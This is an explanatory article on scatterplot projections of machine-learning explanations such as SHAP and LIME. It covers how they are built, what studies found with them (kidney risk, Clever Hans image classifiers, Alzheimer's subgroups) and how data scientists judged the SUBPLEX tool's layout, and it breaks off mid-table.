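# Trust in Two-Dimensional Projections of Model Explanations

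## What is a two-dimensional projection of model explanations?

A two-dimensional projection of model explanations is a scatterplot in which each point represents one prediction by a machine-learning model, positioned according to why the model made it. Nearby points should represent predictions made for similar reasons, so a clump suggests a group of cases with a shared rationale. Analysts draw these plots because each explanation otherwise covers a single prediction, and there can be thousands of them, too many to read individually. A single summary of the whole model, however, hides the differences between cases. In *SUBPLEX*, Chan, Yuan and colleagues (2020) argued for a level in between, the subpopulation, which is a set of cases that the model decides on similar grounds.

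The plots come from dimensionality reduction, a family of methods that represent points with many coordinates using only a few, here two. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling High-dimensional Backstage*, a survey of 133 papers on unreliable projections, treat some distortion as inevitable, because two dimensions leave less freedom to arrange points than the original space. Readers therefore need to judge how far to trust such a plot, but there is little evidence to guide them. de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review by 21 specialists, describe user studies of projections as relatively rare. Studies of projections of explanations are even rarer.

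### Attribution vectors

A local explanation is an account of why a model gave a particular output for a single input. It is often an attribution vector, a list with one number for each input feature's contribution to the output.

An imaginary lender uses a model that scores applicants on four features. The average applicant gets 600 points. Three applicants, Ana, Ben and Carla, each get 520. The table shows each applicant's value for each feature, followed by the points that value adds or removes.

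| Feature | Average | Points per unit | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands a year) | 40 | +2 | 50: +20 | 46: +12 | 25: −30 |
| Debt (% of income) | 30 | −3 | 35: −15 | 34: −12 | 45: −45 |
| Missed payments | 1 | −25 | 4: −75 | 4: −75 | 0: +25 |
| Years of credit history | 10 | +5 | 8: −10 | 9: −5 | 4: −30 |
| Score | 600 | | 520 | 520 | 520 |

Lundberg and Lee (2017) note in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that, for a linear model with independent features, a feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. Ana missed 4 payments against an average of 1, so missed payments contribute −25 × (4 − 1) = −75. Her attribution vector is (+20, −15, −75, −10), and adding its entries to 600 gives her score. Ben's vector is close to hers. Carla has the same score for different reasons.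 She has missed no payments, but she has a low income, heavy debt and a short history.

SHAP, the method that Lundberg and Lee introduced, extends this accounting to models that are not linear. It borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. The calculation starts from a base value, the average prediction, which is the best guess for an applicant about whom one knows nothing. It then reveals the features one at a time and credits each with the change in the expected prediction. In a non-linear model the credit depends on the order in which the features appear, so SHAP averages over all orders, of which four features have 24. The contributions always add up from the base value to the output:

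f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

Here f(x) is the model's output for the input x, φ₀ is the base value, and each other φ is the contribution of one of the M features. The time needed to compute the contributions exactly grows exponentially with the number of features, so software usually approximates them. But *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) presents a fast exact algorithm for models built from decision trees.

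Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced an earlier method, LIME, in *Why Should I Trust You?* LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for instance a text with some of its words removed, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original and limiting the number of features. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation, and they hold only near that input. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even there. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's usual settings do not reproduce Shapley values. LIME and Shapley values can therefore give different vectors for the same prediction, and different plots of the same model.

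### From the model to the plot

Once the model is trained, the analyst computes an attribution vector for every input of interest. For ten thousand applicants and four features, these vectors form a table of ten thousand rows and four columns. An image model can have a column for every pixel, which increases the computing time. In *ShapDBM*, Watkin, Archambault and Telea (2026) needed about 21 hours to approximate Shapley values for almost 100,000 small colour images of digits.

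Next the analyst chooses how to measure the distance between two vectors. The usual default is Euclidean distance, which is straight-line distance. It puts Ana about 10 points from Ben and about 118 from Carla. Cosine distance, a common alternative, depends only on the proportions within each vector. An applicant with half of each of Ana's contributions would have a score of 560. The cosine distance between that applicant and Ana would be zero, while the Euclidean distance would be 40 points. Both answers are valid, so the analyst has to decide whether "similar reasons" means the same mix of reasons, or the same mix at the same strength.

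Distances between long vectors are less reliable. Chan and colleagues showed this with 10,000 synthetic cases, half decided by one feature and half by another. They computed LIME vectors for the cases and added 1,000 to 10,000 columns of random noise. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, became much worse at recovering the two groups as the number of columns grew, but it stayed accurate when they first compressed the vectors with PCA, one of the reduction methods described below. A finished plot may therefore involve two reductions, an early one to clean the vectors and a later one to draw them.

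The drawing step assigns each vector a position on the page. The analyst then colours the points, perhaps by the model's output, by the contribution of one feature, or by cluster. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) colours them by cluster, using HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions. De Bodt's group advises against computing clusters from the two-dimensional positions, since the algorithm will pick up whatever artefacts the layout contains. Computing them from the full vectors avoids that problem, but the clusters can still influence the layout. SUBPLEX uses the cluster labels to help set the positions, increasing the pull between members of the same cluster by 30 percent, so the colours and gaps in such a plot will agree partly by construction.

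Finally, the user selects some points, often by drawing a loop around them, and examines what they have in common. A user who selected Ana and Ben would see an average contribution of −75 points for missed payments and between −16 and 16 points for each of the other features.

### What PCA, MDS, t-SNE and UMAP keep

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread. It plots the points using these two directions as axes. The result is like a shadow of the points, cast from the angle that shows the most variation.

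Multidimensional scaling (MDS) arranges the points so that both long and short distances on the page match the original distances as closely as possible.

t-SNE concentrates on each point's nearest neighbours. It places neighbours together and pushes other points away, with little regard for how large the original distances were.

UMAP has much the same aim as t-SNE but pulls neighbours together more strongly, so its clusters look tighter and more distinct.

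PCA and MDS are global techniques, designed mainly to preserve variance or distances across the whole dataset, while t-SNE and UMAP are local techniques, designed mainly to preserve each point's nearest neighbours. de Bodt and colleagues compared the methods on four datasets: paragraphs from Wikipedia, two collections of cells, and human genomes. t-SNE preserved the largest share of each point's ten nearest neighbours, while PCA and MDS gave the best correlation between original distances and distances in the projection. None of the datasets consisted of explanations, but the difference should carry over to attribution vectors because it follows from what the methods optimise.

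For the lender, MDS would place Ana about twelve times as far from Carla as from Ben where possible. t-SNE would place Ana next to Ben where possible, but a reader could learn little from their distance to Carla about how different she is.

Unlike the axes of an ordinary scatterplot, the axes of a projection usually have no meaning. MDS, t-SNE and UMAP position points only in relation to one another. Rotating or mirroring the picture preserves those relations, so "further right" or "higher up" means nothing in itself. De Bodt and colleagues recommend dropping axis labels such as "t-SNE 1", as well as tick marks, because readers may use them to measure distances that local techniques do not preserve. PCA is an exception because each of its axes is a fixed weighted mix of the original features, and an analyst can look up the weights. With only Ana, Ben and Carla in the data, the first axis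 would consist mostly of the contribution of missed payments, where Carla differs from the other two by 100 points. However, an axis that mixes dozens of features may have no simple name.

### Projecting explanations, inputs or activations

The same reduction methods work on any table of numbers, and plots of quite different things can look alike. The most common alternative is to project the input data itself. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues identify two drawbacks to this. The features have units that can't be compared, such as years of age and cholesterol levels, and nothing in the raw data indicates which features matter for the outcome. In what they call "explanation space", there is one axis per feature and every axis has the units of the model's output, so inputs sit close together when the model gives them the same output for the same reason. If the lender's files also recorded shoe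 size and the model ignored it, shoe size would separate applicants in a plot of the raw data but not in a plot of the attribution vectors, where its value would be zero for everyone.

The effect can be useful. In a simulated example in *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot* (2025), clustering the SHAP values split a single class into two subgroups that the class label alone would not have separated. One subgroup had a positive value for the first feature and a negative value for the second, and the other had the reverse.

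Plotting Shapley values instead of pixels makes the plots clearer for some datasets but not others. Watkin and colleagues applied t-SNE to the pixels of a set of images and, separately, to their Shapley values. They coloured the background of each plot by the class the model would assign at each spot, then counted how many images landed on the colour of their predicted class. For colour images of digits, the share rose from 25 percent with pixels to 85 percent with Shapley values. It fell slightly for handwritten digits, from about 96 percent to 92, and for photographs in four classes, from 49 to 44. The backgrounds depend on another neural network that turns positions back into images, so these figures reflect that network as well as the scatterplots.

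A third kind of plot shows a network's activations, the internal numbers it computes between input and output. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) treats these plots as views of how a network represents its data overall, and as a complement to attribution. Nearby points represent inputs that the network encodes similarly. The coordinates do not correspond to named input features, so closeness does not directly show which features mattered. Not every scatterplot in an explanation tool shows explanations. The one in *MOUNTAINEER* (2024), a system for comparing local explanations, projects the input data.

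### Trust in the model, the explanation and the picture

Suppose the lender's plot looks wrong to a loan officer. The model may be at fault, perhaps because it gives missed payments far too much weight. Or the model may be sound, but the explanation method may have attributed an effect of debt to missed payments. Or the vectors may be right but the plot wrong, with Carla drawn beside Ana although they are 118 points apart. The officer cannot tell from the plot alone which has happened.

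Research on trust has mostly studied these objects one or two at a time. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a single prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once in use. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies sources of uncertainty in how LIME produces explanations. *Vistrust* (2023), which covers charts in general, separates trust in a visualisation from trust in its data. *The State of the Art in Enhancing Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues, 2022) divides the problem into five levels, from the raw data through the learning method and the trained model to the user's expectations, and notes that weaknesses at successive stages accumulate.

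Some experimental evidence suggests that users respond to more than one of these objects. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) crossed three levels of model accuracy with three levels of fidelity, meaning how well the explanation matches the model. Accuracy had the largest effect on trust. For the medium-accuracy system, low-fidelity explanations also reduced trust, but high-fidelity ones did not. Participants trusted the systems most when they saw no explanation.

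Increasing trust in a tool is the wrong goal if the tool is not trustworthy. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes two opposite failures: misuse, where people rely on automation inappropriately, and disuse, where they reject what it can do. Its remedy is calibrated trust, which *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) describes as confidence that tracks a system's actual capabilities and limitations. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) adds that the system's trustworthiness must cause the trust. Someone who believes every plot does not meet this condition, because they would trust a bad plot as much as a good one.

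This definition affects what counts as evidence. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) treats trust as a state of the user and trustworthiness as a property of the system, and observes that many studies still ask only for an overall rating of trust. A high average rating could reflect either good calibration or gullibility. A better test varies the tool's reliability and checks whether people rely on it more when it is more reliable. *How Do We Measure Trust in Visual Data Communication?* (2022) applies the idea to charts, where calibrated trust is the trust readers reach after critically evaluating what they see. A projection of explanations can be faithful to the attribution vectors in one region but not in another, so a calibrated reader would believe the faithful regions and question the others instead of judging the plot as a whole.

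## What have these plots been used to find?

Analysts have used projections of explanations mainly to look for subgroups, such as patients whom a model rates as high-risk for different reasons, and to catch models that rely on the wrong cues. Some findings have held up in tests that did not involve the plot. In most of those cases, the plot illustrated something the analysts had found, or could have found, another way.

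### Two risk factors for kidney failure

Lundberg and colleagues gave an early example, calling their approach a "local explanation embedding". They used records of 10,745 clinic visits by 3,939 people with chronic kidney disease, with 333 features per visit. Their model predicted whether a patient would reach end-stage kidney disease within four years. It used gradient boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before. They computed exact SHAP values for the visits and projected them with PCA.

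The predicted risk rose fairly smoothly from left to right across the plot. Lundberg and colleagues coloured the points by the contribution of one feature at a time. PCA's first axis followed the contribution of creatinine in the blood, which builds up when the kidneys filter poorly. The second followed the contribution of protein in the urine, a sign of kidney damage. Some patients were at risk mainly because of creatinine and others mainly because of urine protein. A PCA plot of the raw data showed no such pattern.

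The only outside check was medical knowledge. Doctors already regarded these two measures as the strongest predictors of kidney failure, so the plot recovered a known fact. PCA also makes this kind of result likely, because it follows the largest variation, and the contributions of a strong predictor vary a lot. A simple ranking of features by average contribution would probably have put the same two measures near the top. Unlike such a ranking, the plot also showed that each measure picked out patients whom the other would miss. An analyst could confirm that by calculating the correlation between the two contributions.

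### Image classifiers that relied on the wrong cues

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, looked for models that get the right answer for the wrong reason. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually watching its trainer's reactions. The researchers explained each prediction with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the classifier's output backwards through the model, dividing it at each step according to how much each unit contributed, until every pixel has a share. Analysts can display the resulting attribution vector as a heat map.

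One of their classifiers, an older type called a Fisher vector model, was trained on a standard collection of about 10,000 photographs and was good at recognising horses. The heat maps showed that for some horse photographs it relied mostly on the lower left corner, where a line of text named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this text.

Reading heat maps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, to search a whole dataset. SpRAy shrinks all the heat maps to the same size and applies spectral clustering, which links each map to the ones most like it and looks for groups with few links between them. The clustering also produces a series of numbers called eigenvalues, and a large jump in the series suggests that the groups are well separated. Analysts can then inspect the groups in the classes with the largest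 jumps.

SpRAy found four groups of horse photographs. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider. In another, it relied on hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. In the other two, one of upright photographs and one of wide ones, it relied on the source tag.

SpRAy also exposed a problem that the researchers had missed when they looked through the heat maps by hand. A neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that the software added to the edges of each photograph to make it square. Aeroplane photographs usually have plain blue sky at the edges, so their padding was unusually uniform.

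Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed both problems by altering the images. When they cut the source tag out of horse photographs, the Fisher vector model's confidence in the label "horse" dropped sharply, while the neural network's output barely changed. When they added a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model's prediction changed from car to horse. Changing the padding strongly affected the neural network's output for aeroplanes. These tests would convince even someone who distrusted the heat maps and the clustering.

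Lapuschkin and colleagues used t-SNE to display the groups in a scatterplot, but they describe that step as optional and "not part of the analysis strictly speaking". SpRAy is therefore good evidence that clustering explanations can reveal faults in a model, but much weaker evidence that people can find those faults by looking at a projection.

### Recovering known subgroups

Altering an image can prove that a model relies on a source tag, but there is no equivalent test for whether a group of patients is a real subtype of a disease. In *Inferring disease subtypes from clusters in explanation space*, Schulz, Chapman-Rounds and colleagues (2020) therefore used data with known subgroups. They merged the classes in each dataset into two broad ones, much as a diagnosis might combine several subtypes, and trained a random forest, a model in which many decision trees vote, to tell only those two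 apart. They then clustered the model's SHAP values and checked whether the clusters matched the original classes, whose labels the model had never seen.

The table shows how well the clusters matched. The measure is adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one.

| Dataset | Hidden classes | Original data | SHAP values | SHAP values after PCA | SHAP values after t-SNE |
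|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Artificial groups | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| Images of clothing | Type of garment | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Brain scans | Age group | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Gene activity in tumours | Immune subtype | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing the original data with explanations. Reducing the SHAP values to two dimensions with PCA never helped, while t-SNE helped a lot with the synthetic data, somewhat with the clothing and slightly with the tumours, but made the result for brain scans a little worse.

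However, projecting data into two dimensions can make groups look more distinct without making them easier to identify. Schulz and colleagues also calculated silhouette scores, which run from −1 to 1 and are higher when groups are compact and far apart. For the tumours, PCA raised the score from 0.13 to 0.59, but the clusters matched the true subtypes no better than before. The wide gaps in that plot were therefore not a sign of greater certainty.

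For the brain scans, the clusters barely matched the age groups even when the plot used explanations. Two subgroups will overlap in such a plot if the model makes its predictions about them for the same reasons, however different the subgroups are in other ways.

### Groups that an insurer's model treated differently

In *StrategyAtlas*, Collaris and van Wijk (2022) built an interactive tool for comparing two projections of the same people, one of their input data and one of the feature contributions. They call a cluster in the second plot a model strategy, meaning a group of cases that the model handles in a distinct way.

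The most informative groups are those that separate in only one of the plots. In Cursor's *Home Stretch*, an article from the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology, Collaris points to a red group and a blue group that are far apart in the plot of contributions but "all mixed together" in the plot of input data. The imaginary lender could see the same thing if its files held dozens of details about each applicant. Two groups alike in nearly all of those details would mix in the plot of input data, but would separate in the plot of contributions if one group had missed payments and the model gave those a lot of weight.

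Once users have found a cluster, they can examine its feature values and contributions in heat maps and density plots, and a small decision tree describes which cases belong to it. SUBPLEX, a slightly earlier system from Chan and colleagues, similarly combined a projection with other views.

Collaris and van Wijk tried StrategyAtlas with Achmea, a large Dutch insurer, on a model for accepting insurance applications automatically. They report that Achmea's data scientists came to understand a complex model and used what they learned to improve the version in production. This test is more practical than most tests of these plots, since a model can be measured before and after a change. But the report comes from the tool's developers, and it does not isolate the effect of the projection. In *RATE-Analytics*, a later account of the project, Collaris, Pechenizkiy and van Wijk (2024) credit the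 whole interactive workflow rather than any single chart.

### Subgroups among people with Alzheimer's disease

Recent studies often plot SHAP values with UMAP and cluster them with HDBSCAN. Justin Lin and Julia Fukuyama did this for gradient boosted trees in *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot*.

Lin and Fukuyama simulated 1,500 cases in which one class split into two subgroups. They had written the rule that assigned the classes, so they could check the clusters against it. The average feature values in each cluster matched the rule, so the two subgroups were real.

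They then used data on 2,422 people from a long-running study of Alzheimer's disease, with 39 features for each person. The model classified people as having normal cognition, mild impairment or Alzheimer's disease, and was right 93 percent of the time. HDBSCAN found seven clusters, three of them mostly people with Alzheimer's.

Two of those three clusters had almost the same average prediction, but for different reasons. They differed in how much two measures of cognition contributed: a dementia rating based on interviews with the patient and a carer, and a short test of abilities such as memory and language. In one cluster, the rating contributed 1.91 on average towards a prediction of Alzheimer's and the test 0.22. In the other, the rating contributed 0.57 and the test 1.21.

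Lin and Fukuyama suggest that the best treatment might differ between the two groups. They did not check whether the groups differed in how the disease progressed or how patients responded to treatment. Without that evidence, the clusters may only show which of two overlapping measures the model relied on for each patient.

Another result from the same data shows that these plots depend closely on the model. In a UMAP plot of the raw data, people with normal cognition formed two groups, which differed in a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's. In the SHAP values, both groups fell into a single cluster because the variant contributed about equally to the model's predictions for both.

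Lin and Fukuyama tested the procedure further in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, where they compared a single decision tree, gradient boosted trees and a neural network. On the Alzheimer's data, the three models were about equally accurate, at 91 to 93 percent, but their UMAP plots looked very different:

- The decision tree produced many small clumps, each matching one of the tree's end points.
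- The boosted trees separated the three diagnoses and split each one into several subgroups.
- The neural network set people with normal cognition apart, but showed a continuous progression from mild impairment to Alzheimer's, with no separate subgroups.

When Lin and Fukuyama coloured the neural network's plot using the clusters from the boosted trees, members of the same cluster still tended to be close together, but the gaps between clusters disappeared. The gaps may therefore come from the stepwise way trees make decisions rather than from distinct kinds of patient. The comparison is imperfect because the neural network could use only the 737 people with complete records.

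In the simulated data, however, where the subgroups were real, the same four main groups appeared in the plots for all three models. Comparing several models is therefore a useful check, which the separate Alzheimer's subgroups did not pass.

Both papers applied boosted trees and HDBSCAN to the same 2,422 people, but the first found three Alzheimer's clusters and the second found two. The contrast between the interview rating and the short test appeared in both papers, which makes it more believable than any particular number of subgroups, although it is still a finding about the model. Lin and Fukuyama warn that UMAP tends to split data into too many clusters and to position those clusters poorly, so they used a PCA plot of each cluster's average SHAP values to judge how the clusters related to one another.

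### Clusters computed from the plot itself

Other analysts run the clustering algorithm on the UMAP coordinates, despite the risk of picking up artefacts of the layout. Cohen, Huan and Ni did this in *Shapley-based Explainable AI for Clustering Applications in Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis* (2023), using 59,077 images from a semiconductor factory, of which experts had labelled about 1,000 as faulty. When they clustered features extracted from the images, the faults did not form groups of their own. When they clustered the SHAP values of a neural network trained on the experts' labels, most faults of one type fell into a single cluster, and most of the other type fell into two.

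This improvement is less impressive than it looks. SHAP values add up to the model's output, so the explanations of an accurate classifier tend to separate the classes it predicts. The network had already learned to distinguish the two types of fault, and the plot largely displayed that distinction.

Cohen and colleagues had a better check in their second study, which used NASA's simulated data on jet engines and a neural network that predicted which parts would fail and how long each engine would last. They found 16 clusters across the network's different predictions. For each cluster, they looked for a rule with no more than two conditions on the original measurements. For 12 of the 16, the rule had a precision above 0.85, meaning that more than 85 percent of the flights that met the conditions belonged to the cluster. For example, two limits on fan speed described the main cluster for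 fan failure with a precision of 0.97. The worst rule had a precision of 0.53.

An engineer can apply such a rule without seeing the plot, and can judge whether it makes physical sense. One rule used only altitude, and it separated the two clusters for remaining engine life almost perfectly. Cohen and colleagues took this as a hint that the model might work better if adjusted for flight conditions.

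*Domain-Adversarial Neural Network and Explainable AI for Reducing Tissue-of-Origin Signal* (2025) describes a cancer study that depends even more on the layout. The researchers trained boosted trees to predict from a neural network's activations whether patients were alive or dead. They projected the SHAP values with UMAP, linked each patient to their 400 nearest neighbors in the UMAP coordinates, and divided the resulting network of patients into subpopulations.

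To find out what distinguished the subpopulations, the researchers trained another classifier to recognise them and computed its SHAP values too. This describes the groups but does not confirm that they are real. UMAP derives its coordinates from the data, so a classifier can learn to recognise a boundary even if UMAP created it. It would be better evidence to find the same groups in the full SHAP values, or to show that survival differs between them in a new set of patients.

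The findings about the source tag and the padding are the most secure, because anyone can alter an image and watch the prediction change. One can also check the kidney risk factors and the best engine rules without a projection. The Alzheimer's subgroups depend on the choice of model, and the cancer subpopulations depend on both the model and the layout.

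## What did data scientists say when shown such a plot?

The analysts in the previous section mostly interpreted plots they had made themselves. The most direct evidence of how other people react comes from Chan and colleagues, who interviewed five data scientists about SUBPLEX in 2020. All five paid close attention to the projection, and most were sceptical about where it placed the points. Participants still kept using it, and everyone agreed that going through every feature was troublesome.

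### The tool and the credit data

SUBPLEX grew out of a year's work with a retail finance company on explaining its credit-scoring system. Its intended users, people who build such models, wanted to know whether a model used different features for different groups of customers, which features mattered after the strongest were removed, and whether meaningless information could change its predictions.

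The tool is a widget inside a Jupyter notebook, a document in which data scientists write and run code piece by piece. One of its two linked parts is the projection, which shows each applicant's attribution vector as a point coloured by cluster. A square marks the most central member of each cluster, and clicking it highlights the whole cluster.

The other part is a table with a row for each feature. Each row has one bar per cluster, showing the feature's average contribution there, and overlaid histograms showing how its contributions vary within each cluster. When a user draws a loop around points in the projection, the table adds bars for the selection. The user can then turn the selection into a new cluster or export it to the notebook.

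The data came from FICO, an American credit-scoring company that released them for a competition on explainable machine learning. They describe people applying to borrow against the value of their homes. Chan and colleagues used 6,600 applicants with 37 features and trained a neural network to predict whether each application succeeded. OpenML's *FICO-HELOC-cleaned* (2023), a tidied copy of the data, has only 23 features besides the outcome. The extra features in SUBPLEX probably come from giving each value of a category its own yes-or-no column. Two of the 23 features are categories, with nine and seven possible values, so splitting them this way makes exactly 37. With five clusters, someone reading the whole table would have to compare 185 bars.

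Before the interviews, the researchers worked through three cases with experts in the field. In the first, an expert found five groups of applicants whose predictions depended on different features, such as recent credit inquiries or the age of their accounts. In the second, the expert replaced the strongest features with random numbers and retrained the model. After that, no feature contributed much for about two-thirds of the applicants. In the third, the expert added columns of random noise, which contributed most in the clusters that had no clear rationale.

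### The interviews

Chan and colleagues then recruited five more data scientists, two men and three women, with three months to five years of experience building models. Each interview lasted an hour and began with an introduction to the tool and the credit data. The participants then explored the tool, explained what each part did, and gave their impressions and concerns.

Some data scientists first asked, "where are the axes in the scatterplot?" When the interviewer explained that the points were projections of the data, they asked what the locations meant. One participant wondered "what does this space actually means" and found it "quite abstract". The participants became very interested after the interviewer explained that the plot approximated how similar the points were, and one asked for more information about the calculation.

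While trying to make sense of the projection, participants selected different sets of points, exported them and carefully compared their statistics to see whether the sets really differed. This is a sensible test, because if two distant groups have the same contributions, the gap between them is misleading. The test is worse at finding similar applicants whom the plot has scattered, because a user who selects one of them has no reason to select the others.

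Participants also often selected outliers. They were used to judging a model by how it handled most cases, but when they saw a projection they became curious about the points in the corners and asked about those points' features. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that such a display draws attention to anomalies.

It also means that the layout guided people who doubted it. A loan officer who distrusts the lender's plot may still click on Carla first because her point is far from the others. That does little harm if the officer then reads her attribution vector. But if the layout places an unusual applicant's point among many others, the officer may never look at that applicant. SUBPLEX can highlight outliers identified by a separate algorithm, which would help, but the researchers do not report whether participants used this option.

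The participants doubted the model and its explanations as well as the plot. By comparing clusters in the tool, they noticed that features the developers had scrambled made surprisingly large contributions in one or two clusters. They suggested that the model might be overfitted, meaning that it had learned accidental patterns in its training data, or that information about the outcome had leaked into the inputs. They also suspected that the explanation method might not be producing legitimate explanations.

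### Three kinds of doubt

Chan and colleagues attribute participants' scepticism about the layout to their knowledge of dimensionality reduction. But they also report that some data scientists were unfamiliar with projections, were confused at first by the scaling and distances, and so interacted with the plot less.

Both accounts could be true. If "most" of the five means three or four, one or two people could have been unfamiliar with the technique. Someone may also know how to prepare data with dimensionality reduction but not how to read a plot made with it. A person who has mainly used PCA has good reason to ask for axes, since PCA has them.

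The claim that the scepticism was informed rests on the researchers' interpretation of the interviews, because the published remarks are not enough to confirm it. The researchers do not identify who said what, and none of the quotations mentions a specific weakness of dimensionality reduction. The quotation they give straight after mentioning participants' expertise, about the abstract space, expresses confusion.

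The interviews make more sense if one separates informed doubt, confusion about the encoding, and distrust of numbers whose origin is unknown.

Someone with informed doubt understands what the plot is supposed to show but questions whether it does. A loan officer might accept that points close together represent applicants with similar reasons behind their results, but ask whether Ben really is Ana's closest match or only looks that way in two dimensions. The officer can check by comparing Ana's attribution vector with Ben's and those of other applicants. If Ben's is the closest, the doubt should go away.

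Someone who is confused about the encoding does not know what a position represents, and so cannot judge whether it is right. They would be just as confused by an excellent projection as by a terrible one, so their confusion does not indicate the projection's quality. An explanation can help, as it did in the interviews, and Chan and colleagues conclude that users need to learn to read the plot before they can use it to interpret a model. But they did not test whether participants read it correctly after the explanation. A person who has just learned that nearby points are similar may then assume that a gap twice as wide means twice the difference.

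In the study's clearest statement of distrust, one participant called the table's ranking of features interesting but did not trust it, because they did not know how the tool had generated the numbers. The participant suggested exporting the distributions to see where the values came from. The remark was about the ranking, so it is not evidence of distrust in the layout.

That was a reasonable request, because SUBPLEX can rank features either by their average contribution in a chosen cluster or by how much the distribution of their contributions differs between clusters. It measures that difference with the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one histogram into another. If missed payments subtracted 75 points for everyone in one cluster and added 25 for everyone in another, the distance would be 100 points. SUBPLEX sums these distances over all pairs of clusters and ranks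 the features with the largest totals first. A feature can therefore rank first by one method and much lower by the other, and a user who sees only the order cannot tell why.

The remedy for this kind of distrust is to show where a number comes from. Teaching this participant to read scatterplots would not have helped, and they would have raised the same objection to a quality score for the projection if nobody explained how the tool had calculated it.

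### A layout designed to emphasise clusters

The participants had more reason to doubt the layout than their recorded remarks suggest. By design, SUBPLEX makes clusters look tighter in two ways. Chan and colleagues describe both in their paper but report no comments from participants about either, so there is no evidence that this tightening made the participants sceptical.

The layout uses Local Affine Multidimensional Projection (LAMP), which first places a sample of the data, the control points, and then fits all the other points around them. LAMP is fast, which matters in an interactive tool. Clustering and drawing the credit data took about three seconds.

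SUBPLEX finds clusters with K-means, then chooses control points at random from each cluster. It shrinks the distances between control points in the same cluster by 30 percent, leaves the distances between clusters unchanged, and uses MDS to place the control points on the page.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla were control points, with Ana and Ben in one cluster and Carla in another. SUBPLEX would reduce the distance between Ana and Ben from about 10 points to 7 and keep the distance between Ana and Carla at 118. The target distances for MDS would then put Carla about 17 times as far from Ana as Ben is, when the true figure is about 12.

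LAMP places each remaining applicant using a separate transformation from the original space to the page. For an applicant with attribution vector x, it looks for the transformation f that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ αᵢ ‖f(xᵢ) − yᵢ‖², where αᵢ = 1 / ‖xᵢ − x‖²

Here xᵢ is the attribution vector of control point i, yᵢ is that control point's position on the page, and αᵢ is its weight. The sum measures how badly f misplaces the control points, giving the most weight to those closest to x. f can rotate the data, shift them and flatten them onto a plane, but it cannot stretch them. This restriction helps preserve distances. LAMP finds the best f and applies it to x to get the applicant's position.

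SUBPLEX makes its second adjustment at this stage, raising αᵢ by 30 percent whenever control point i is in the same cluster as the applicant. If an applicant is exactly halfway between two control points from different clusters, the two would normally have equal weight, but SUBPLEX gives the one from the applicant's own cluster 57 percent of the total.

The extra weight makes no difference if a single transformation can place every control point perfectly, but that is very unlikely with 37 features and two dimensions. Two applicants with almost identical vectors can therefore end up further apart than they should be, only because K-means put them in different clusters.

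The participants asked about axes, but a LAMP plot has none to label. LAMP uses a separate transformation for each applicant, so no direction has the same meaning across the whole plot.

Emphasising clusters is defensible in a tool for studying subpopulations because it makes the groups easier to see and select. But users may take a visible gap as proof that the groups are distinct. K-means produces as many clusters as the user requests, even when the data form one continuous spread, and the adjustments can then widen the gaps between those clusters in the plot.

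Chan and colleagues do not show the credit data with the adjustments turned off, so it is unknown how much they affected the plot that participants saw. In a test on synthetic data with 30 features, LAMP, MDS and t-SNE all showed the three clusters clearly without needing the emphasis, but well-separated clusters are an easy case.

The table is a better place to check whether clusters are distinct, because it shows the contributions themselves. Differences between the average bars are not enough, since K-means would also produce them by cutting a continuous spread in half. The histograms are more useful because the two halves of such a spread would meet or overlap with no gap between them. The participants paid considerable attention to these histograms and asked to export the statistics behind them. Both were sensible, whether or not the participants had this problem in mind.

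### How much five interviews can establish

Chan and colleagues wanted general impressions from a varied group and acknowledge that the study lacks quantitative evidence. Five people are too few to show how common scepticism is among data scientists, let alone among loan officers or doctors. All five also saw the same credit data, so it is unclear whether they were reacting to this example or to projections of explanations in general.

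The researchers did not measure trust or check whether participants' conclusions were correct. They also did not compare a faithful layout with a distorted one, which would have shown whether doubt increased when the plot got worse. The interviews therefore cannot show whether participants' trust was calibrated.

The study had no comparison group working without the projection. The participants agreed that reading every feature was troublesome, which is believable, particularly since there were 37 of them, but their opinion does not prove that the projection made anyone faster or more accurate.

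The participants' criticism of the layout is probably more reliable than their praise for the tool. People tend to be polite about software when talking to the team that made it, but these participants still raised doubts about the layout, its most prominent feature.

### The journal version

In August 2022, VIDA, a research group at New York University, posted a notice titled *SUBPLEX paper in IEEE CG&A*, announcing a revised account of the tool in a special issue on human-centred visualisation and AI explainability. The new version has a different lead author, Jun Yuan, and reports a different study.

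| | 2020 version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
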